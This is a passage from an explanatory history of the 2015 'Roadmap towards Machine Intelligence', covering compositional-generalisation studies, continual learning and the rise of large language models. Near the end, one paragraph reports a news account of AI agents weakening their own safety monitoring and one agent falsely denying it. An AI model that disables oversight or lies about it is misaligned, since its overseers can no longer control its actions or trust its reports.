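CommAI-mini goes some way towards meeting this concern. Baroni and colleagues based its order on a hierarchy from the theory of formal languages, which ranks families of strings by the machinery needed to recognise them. Feyereisl and colleagues suggested a measure borrowed from physics. They group together all histories that lead to the same predictions about the future, and call each group a state. If $p_i$ is the long-run probability of being in state $i$, the complexity is

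$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is the average amount of information, in bits, that one must remember about the past to predict as well as possible. For a stream that repeats AB forever, one needs to know only which of the two letters came last, so $C = 1$. FJG has three equally likely states, so $C = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, which matches Baroni and colleagues' view that FJG takes more memory. Feyereisl and colleagues extended the measure to tasks where an agent also acts, but left its use in designing a curriculum to later work. The measure also doesn't account for how the learner works, which partly determines how difficult a task is.

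Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, raised a broader objection that applies to the Learner's blank start. He argued that no single set of built-in assumptions is best for learning every kind of task, so researchers who want human-like generality should give their agents abilities and environments that resemble those of people. If this is right, strings of random letters may be poor training material, since a learner that excels at them may have acquired habits that don't suit other tasks. The roadmap's answer was to have the Learner interact with real people fairly soon, but no Learner got that far.

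### The missing design

By 2019 the main complaint was that the roadmap left out the hardest part. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) reviewed earlier attempts to chart a route to human-level AI in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*. One was a 2009 workshop of 13 experts, who agreed on little because each tended to favour a route that suited their own research. Gruetzemacher and Paradice credited Mikolov and colleagues with the only end-to-end proposal for training such a machine and thought it had remained relatively valid, but they found no concrete suggestions in it for long-term memory, mastering different types of learning, or combining old skills into new ones. They also wanted a map of many interconnected routes, and in a second paper, *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (2019), they designed a series of workshops to produce one.

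Members of the Facebook group had already spent about two years studying one part of this gap, the ability to recombine skills, when Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote. In the roadmap's dialogues, a Learner that has learned to move two and three times should need little further training to turn left three times. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested whether neural networks generalise in this way.

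They simplified CommAI-env's navigation tasks into SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that each have one correct translation into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The network is given the correct actions for every training command, with no exploring, reward or stream of bits. This is much easier than the roadmap's setting, so failures here are stronger evidence of a network's limits.

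Lake and Baroni used pairs of recurrent networks, one to read the command and the other to write the actions. They tried 180 variants, trained each on 100,000 presentations, and tested them on commands they had held back from training in different ways.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 or more actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
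| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

With a random split, one of the better networks still got about 93% right after seeing only 4% of the commands, but the pieces of each test command also appeared in many training commands. In the "jump" test, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, though they also saw "walk twice", "run twice" and the rest. They almost never worked out "jump twice". They did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so they had seen how it combines with other actions.

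Lake and Baroni acknowledged that the pure "jump" test may be unfair to a machine, which has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added a few combinations to the training. The best network reached 38.3% with 8 combinations, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples where a person would probably need one. Some errors were bizarre. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

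A small translation experiment gave a similar result. After seeing "I am daxy" with its French translation 1,000 times, a network was tested on eight simple variations, such as "he is daxy", and translated only one correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the word was "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions.

The networks may have failed on "jump" because they never learned to represent the new verb as similar to the old ones. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), found failures even when the words were familiar and only their combination was new. The review *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports perfect accuracy on random splits, but only 12.5% where success depends on a systematic rule.

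Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, showed that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was designed for. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other. A high SCAN score is therefore poor evidence that a network has a general ability to recombine what it has learned.

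Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, asked whether an ordinary network could learn to combine skills. The skills were lookup tables that replace every three-bit string with another. If table *g* turns 000 into 010 and table *c* turns 010 into 101, then applying *g* and then *c* turns 000 into 101. A network that has learned both tables and how to follow the instruction to combine them should need no further examples.

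They first showed that a suitable network exists. They designed a scheme for keeping track of which table to apply next, and trained the network's internal units to follow it. The network then got 96% of all questions right without having practised any combinations. They then removed this help and trained 50,000 networks on examples alone, using eight tables and the 64 ways of applying two in succession. For each combination, they held back two of the eight inputs from training. About 2% of the networks got more than 80% of the held-back questions right, and 0.75% got more than 90%.

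The networks' starting weights did not explain which ones succeeded. Chance factors in training, such as the order of the tasks, seemed to matter more. Liška and colleagues suggested combining ordinary training with an evolutionary search that would breed from the rare successes. Those successes are encouraging because they show that a standard network can arrive at a compositional solution without special machinery. But in the second half of training each network saw 448 distinct questions, on average about 2,200 times each, and most still failed. The roadmap's Learner was supposed to combine known skills without needing thousands of examples.

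### From the scripted world to plain text

It is unclear when Facebook stopped developing CommAI-env. By April 2020 Mikolov had moved to the Czech Technical University and Kruszewski to Naver Labs Europe. That month they published work they had done at Facebook on another of the roadmap's requirements, that a machine should keep learning without separate training and testing phases. *Evaluating Online Continual Learning with CALM* (Kruszewski, Sorodoc and Mikolov, 2020) left out the Teacher, the rewards and the simulated world. Its networks predicted ordinary text that switched without warning between five languages, or between four sources such as news and Wikipedia.

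Each network predicts the next piece of text, receives a score, and only then learns from that text. When the text switches to a language the network has read before but forgotten, the network makes a burst of errors. Kruszewski and colleagues measured how bad the burst was and how long it lasted.

Their best method combined several small networks, or experts, and kept adjusting how much weight each one received. After every batch of text it chose the weights $w$ that would have predicted that batch best:

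$$w_{\text{next}} = \underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \text{error}\big(p(w),\, y\big)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the experts' combined prediction for the batch and $y$ is the actual text. An expert whose weight is near zero barely changes, so it keeps what it has learned about other languages. When the language changed about every 10,000 characters, one large network took 6.8 batches on average to recover from a switch, while five experts with this method took 3.7. In a version with 30 experts, the weights also reflected real relationships between the languages, with French and Spanish relying on similar experts and Czech using the most distinctive set.

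When there was ten times as much text between switches, however, the single large network had slightly lower perplexity overall, though it still recovered more slowly. Kruszewski and colleagues also tried transformers, which did worse than they expected. They suspected that transformers are sensitive to the amount of data and to training schedules that researchers had tuned for a different setting. The streams were short, at most 10 million characters or 2 million words. Kruszewski and colleagues left adapting transformers to future work, along with systems that use what they know to get better at learning, which Mikolov had been hoping to build since 2013.

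## Large language models take another route, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020, a month after Kruszewski, Sorodoc and Mikolov published their work on continual learning, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its training nearly reversed the roadmap's order. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni wanted a machine to learn characters, commands, errands and conversation first, and to read ordinary text near the end. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only on ordinary text. For later models, developers added instructions, human feedback and rewarded tasks after the training on text.

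### Reading first

Researchers call the reading stage pretraining. The network goes through a great mass of text and keeps predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, its error is

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error. Mikolov had trained his recurrent networks towards the same goal more than a decade earlier, with far less text.

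*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model trained on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could often learn a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, which is known as in-context learning. Given a few solved problems, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. Given the definition of an invented word, it could usually use the word in a sensible sentence. Lake and Baroni's small translation network had mostly failed a similar test.

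LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss the training that follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model produces many answers, people rate them, and the system adjusts its parameters to favour the good ones. If the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current family of models that first learn from web pages, code, images and, in some sizes, audio. They then learn to follow instructions and to write out their reasoning before they answer.

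### What the roadmap got right

Language has become the general interface to such machines. In Tau2, one of the tests Google ran on Gemma 4, a model talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and issues commands to the company's software. This resembles the Learner's job of turning the Teacher's loose requests into exact commands. The largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, scored 86% on the shop tasks, compared with 7% for its predecessor of similar size.

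Mikolov and colleagues expected the machine to see by reading labels from a separate recognition program. Gemma 4 instead converts pieces of an image into lists of numbers in the same form as the ones it uses for words. Language is no longer the machine's only input, though people mostly use it to communicate with the machine.

The prediction about programming has proved even more accurate. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems stated in English, the same Gemma model scored 80%, up from 29% for its predecessor. METR, an independent evaluator, tested much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The best public models completed half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation,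 which make up much of the work of AI research.

The roadmap's scientific assistant was meant to look facts up instead of storing them all. Search does help language models answer the very hard expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It raised the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 19.5% to 26.5%, and that of a model with fewer active parameters from 8.7% to 17.2%. But these models also store an enormous number of facts from their training text, which the roadmap's machine was supposed to do without. There is less agreement about the roadmap's most ambitious example, advising a newcomer on where to contribute to cancer research. LeCun expects AI to work as "a staff of diligent research assistants" for a long time, with people still deciding what it should work on.

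### What it got wrong

The roadmap's clearest mistake was to have the machine start out blank. Mikolov and colleagues had good reasons not to write knowledge into a machine by hand, and developers of language models don't do that either. The models learn grammar, facts and the conventions of conversation from text, so no Teacher has to train them out of babbling one reward at a time. The ordinary web turned out to supply most of the dataset for teaching communication that Mikolov had thought was missing. Developers added a much smaller amount of instruction and feedback. LeCun, who had spent at least ten years on predicting video, was also surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text.

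Developers also did not need an artificial world to get started. GPT-3 could add numbers and use new words without first being trained in one.

Bit-level input also looks like a needless handicap. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, or roughly $2^{18}$, so identifying one token takes about 18 bits. A Learner receiving one bit per step would need 18 steps for what Gemma takes in at once, and would first have to discover where each token began. Images are far worse. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model takes in patches of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values each. At eight bits per value, one patch comes to

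$$48 \times 48 \times 3 \times 8 = 55{,}296$$

bits.

That same model does give some support to the idea behind the bits, which was to build in as little as possible. Google replaced the 550-million-parameter vision component used in its larger models with a single layer of 35 million parameters. The model still scored 69% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, compared with 74% for the next larger model, which kept the component. A network can evidently learn to interpret images with few specialized parts, provided someone divides each image into patches and labels their positions.

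Whether existing methods were "far from adequate" depends partly on what counts as a method. The transformer replaced the recurrent networks of 2015, but next-word prediction, gradient training and networks of fixed size all survived, and they got much further than Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni thought they could. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained in 2024 that hardware had improved enormously while algorithms had hardly changed (Krutský, 2024, *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton*). He meant this as a criticism of the field and predicted diminishing returns, but it is also awkward for the roadmap's call for new methods.

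Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni had also doubted that useful structure would arise by itself in a very large network of fixed size. Baroni later co-wrote *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), which found some in five pretrained models. Each model had a distinct phase of processing in which its internal representations varied in unusually many independent ways. In this phase the models first formed a full linguistic abstraction of their input, and the representations became useful for other tasks. Representations from this phase in one model also predicted those in another. Nobody designed this structure, though it is not the network of linked skills that the three researchers had in mind.

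### Does reinforcement learning vindicate the plan?

Since about 2024, developers have trained language models on many tasks with automatic checks, and some of this work looks very much like what the roadmap proposed. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded a pretrained model for correct final answers in a set format. Simple scripts checked its output, and nobody showed this version of the model worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. During training it began writing longer chains of reasoning and going back over its steps.

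Developers also order tasks by difficulty. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes training its model on easier problems before harder ones. It also tracked the model's success rate $s_i$ on each problem and chose problems in proportion to $1-s_i$, so a problem the model solved 20% of the time came up eight times as often as one it solved 90% of the time. This resembles the roadmap's idea of letting the Learner find its own path through a level.

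The scripted checker, the reward at the end and the graded tasks all work, but the kind of learner they work on is a problem for the roadmap. A learner that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt needs on average $1/p$ attempts to earn its first reward. DeepSeek's model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and at a 15.6% success rate it would solve problems like those in the competition about once in six attempts. A Learner sending random bits in CommAI-mini would almost never succeed. Training by reward is practical when the learner already succeeds now and then, and in today's systems that initial ability comes from pretraining.

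The roadmap's early copying lessons were meant to raise $p$ in this way, but no Learner ever showed that they could raise it far enough. Mikolov's view has shifted somewhat. In the 2024 conversation he agreed with Sutton that supervised learning, in which a system sees the right answers, may be a necessary part of any system based on reinforcement learning or evolution.

### Combining skills and learning from little

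In the abstract of his talk *Language Modeling and Artificial Intelligence*, Mikolov (2021) still found it unclear how much progress the field had made towards "truly intelligent language models". He wanted models that learn continually, generalise to new tasks from little data, and form long-term memories, which are the parts of the roadmap that people still argue about.

The most progress has been in combining skills. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) tested a descendant of GPT-3 on SCAN, the set of commands on which Lake and Baroni's networks had failed. They used 14 examples to show the model how to split a long command into short ones and translate these in turn. It got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including the one with longer commands. When the examples showed step-by-step reasoning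 without the splitting, it got 16%. The model could therefore combine the pieces, but it used a method that people had worked out.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages instead of using a larger model. Each language had new word meanings and only a few examples. If "lug" stands for a blue circle, "lug fep" for three blue circles and "zup" for a yellow circle, the network should answer "zup fep" with three yellow circles. It did about as well as the people who took the same test, and made similar mistakes. A version trained for SCAN made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands.

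This is probably the best evidence for the roadmap's idea that a machine can learn to learn from artificial tasks. The network got better at combining by practising it, without any mechanism designed for it. But the skill did not extend far beyond what the network had practised, and it failed on every SCAN command that required a longer output than those in training.

Whether machines learn from as few examples as people depends on whether pretraining data counts. The roadmap's goal was to match a person "with similar prior knowledge", and a pretrained model that picks up a task from three examples may well meet it. But pretraining such a model can take far more text than a child encounters. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition in training language models on little text, set their upper limit at 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 13. GPT-3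 was trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which the learner may interact with a teacher model, an arrangement similar to the one the roadmap proposed.

LeCun doubts that large language models can reliably handle questions unlike those in their training data. Developers can pay experts to supply good answers to common questions, but the supply of less common ones is endless. He argues that when a question falls outside the training set, a system that seemed very clever can suddenly appear to lack a basic concept. More training lets the system handle more questions, but he thinks some will always fall outside what it has learned.

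### Memory and continual learning

A language model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, is something like a working memory. This memory has improved quickly. One test hides eight similar items in a conversation of about 128,000 tokens and asks for a particular one. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 66%, while its predecessor scored 13.5%. A user can put instructions for a new skill into the context, and software can save notes and load them again later. This does some of what Mikolov and colleagues wanted from a store of skills, but the skill doesn't become part of the model, and the model loses anything that isn't saved.

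A large language model's parameters usually stay fixed once developers release it. The pretraining data for Gemma 4 end in January 2025, about 18 months before the report came out. The roadmap's Learner was supposed to have no such cutoff, because it would never stop training.

Updating the parameters during use is possible but still has the old problem of forgetting. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then update its parameters using them. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, up from about 33%. As it studied further passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that investors have funded Adaption Labs, a startup working on models that learn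 during use.

### LeCun's objection to language

Mikolov and colleagues thanked LeCun in the roadmap for discussions, but he has since become the best-known opponent of building intelligence on language. He argues that a model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving every possible word a probability, but can't do the same for every possible video frame. Even a 48-by-48 colour patch has $2^{55{,}296}$ possible values, a number with more than 16,000 digits, and most of the detail in video is unpredictable. LeCun therefore wants a system to learn an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and to make its predictions in that representation.

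In the next step, such a system would predict the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. It could then search for a series of actions that leads to a goal, including in situations it has never encountered. LeCun says a pure language model just produces one token after another. He calls generating many answers and picking the best "a very primitive form" of search, and he thinks the search should not take place in language at all.

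LeCun's last point doesn't apply to the roadmap, which required language only at the machine's input and output. It applies better to current models that reason by writing. Even in these models, the abstract representations described by Cheng and colleagues suggest that some of the processing happens outside the written words, though the findings don't show that the models use these representations to plan. LeCun's criticism does apply to the roadmap's expectation that perception could be added later with only new lessons. He tried for years to get from video what others got from text, and found video much harder. But the success of text also counts against his own expectation that vision had to come first. Language models already do the long software jobs in METR's tests, which require a good deal of planning.

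### The statement on risk, eleven years later

"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" put machines that could compete with humans "years, if not decades" away. Less than 11 years later, models could handle METR's 27-hour tasks. METR also estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. "Years" was a fair forecast, but the paper's assurance that there would be enough time to discuss existential threats looks weaker, because models are closing the remaining gap so quickly.

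They also expected AI to remain a tool under its users' control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) on two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Because the agents were carrying out ordinary requests, this was a failure of the kind of control the roadmap relied on, though it is a long way from computers taking over the world for their own reasons.

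Mikolov does not seem to have become more worried about AI. In *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý*, an announcement by his institute, CIIRC, the podcast's host sums up Mikolov's view as "AI is not a threat". In the 2024 conversation, he and Sutton criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, for warning about the dangers of AI.

### Where the authors went

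Of the three, Joulin became the most involved in large language models. He co-wrote *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced Meta's family of openly released language models, and later moved to Google DeepMind, where he became a core contributor to Gemma.

Baroni kept working on communication but dropped the Teacher. In 2017 he was still giving talks on "an evaluation roadmap for general AI", according to his CV at ICREA, the Catalan research institution he joined in 2019. His research statement in ICREA's *Marco Baroni* describes a different project, in which specialised networks face tasks that they can only solve together and have to develop their own way of communicating. He considers it hopeless to write out a full protocol for them by hand. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* had briefly suggested training several Learners that would teach each other, but they would also have had a scripted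 Teacher and its language.

While still at Facebook, Mikolov pursued the roadmap's conjecture about growth by studying cellular automata, the grids of cells that had helped to inspire it. In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) devised a measure of how fast complexity grows in these systems. They used it to automatically find rules that produce behaviour similar to Conway's Game of Life, in which elaborate moving patterns arise from a few rules. They thought that open-ended evolution of this kind might be a prerequisite for general AI. Mikolov told TU Delft that he had once hoped recurrent networks would be a shortcut, with complexity emerging inside their memory, but that their memory was too limited.

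Mikolov has also returned to language models. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024) notes that language models, like people, can't immediately answer what 56 times 37 is, and proposes special tokens that give a model time for more computation before it replies. Mikolov also co-founded BottleCap AI, which builds smaller and faster language models, according to *Jaroslav Beck*, a profile of his co-founder by the conference Slush. Sedlák's *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu* reports that the company has released less demanding versions of models from Nvidia and Google.

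Mikolov doesn't mention the roadmap in his TU Delft interview. He comes closer to discussing it in an interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, where he says he joined Facebook to study how a machine could learn from communication without well-defined rewards or supervision. He adds that for most of his career he had very ambitious goals, such as developing "real AI", and failed to reach them. He describes word2vec and his recurrent language models as simplified parts left over from larger projects that had not worked.
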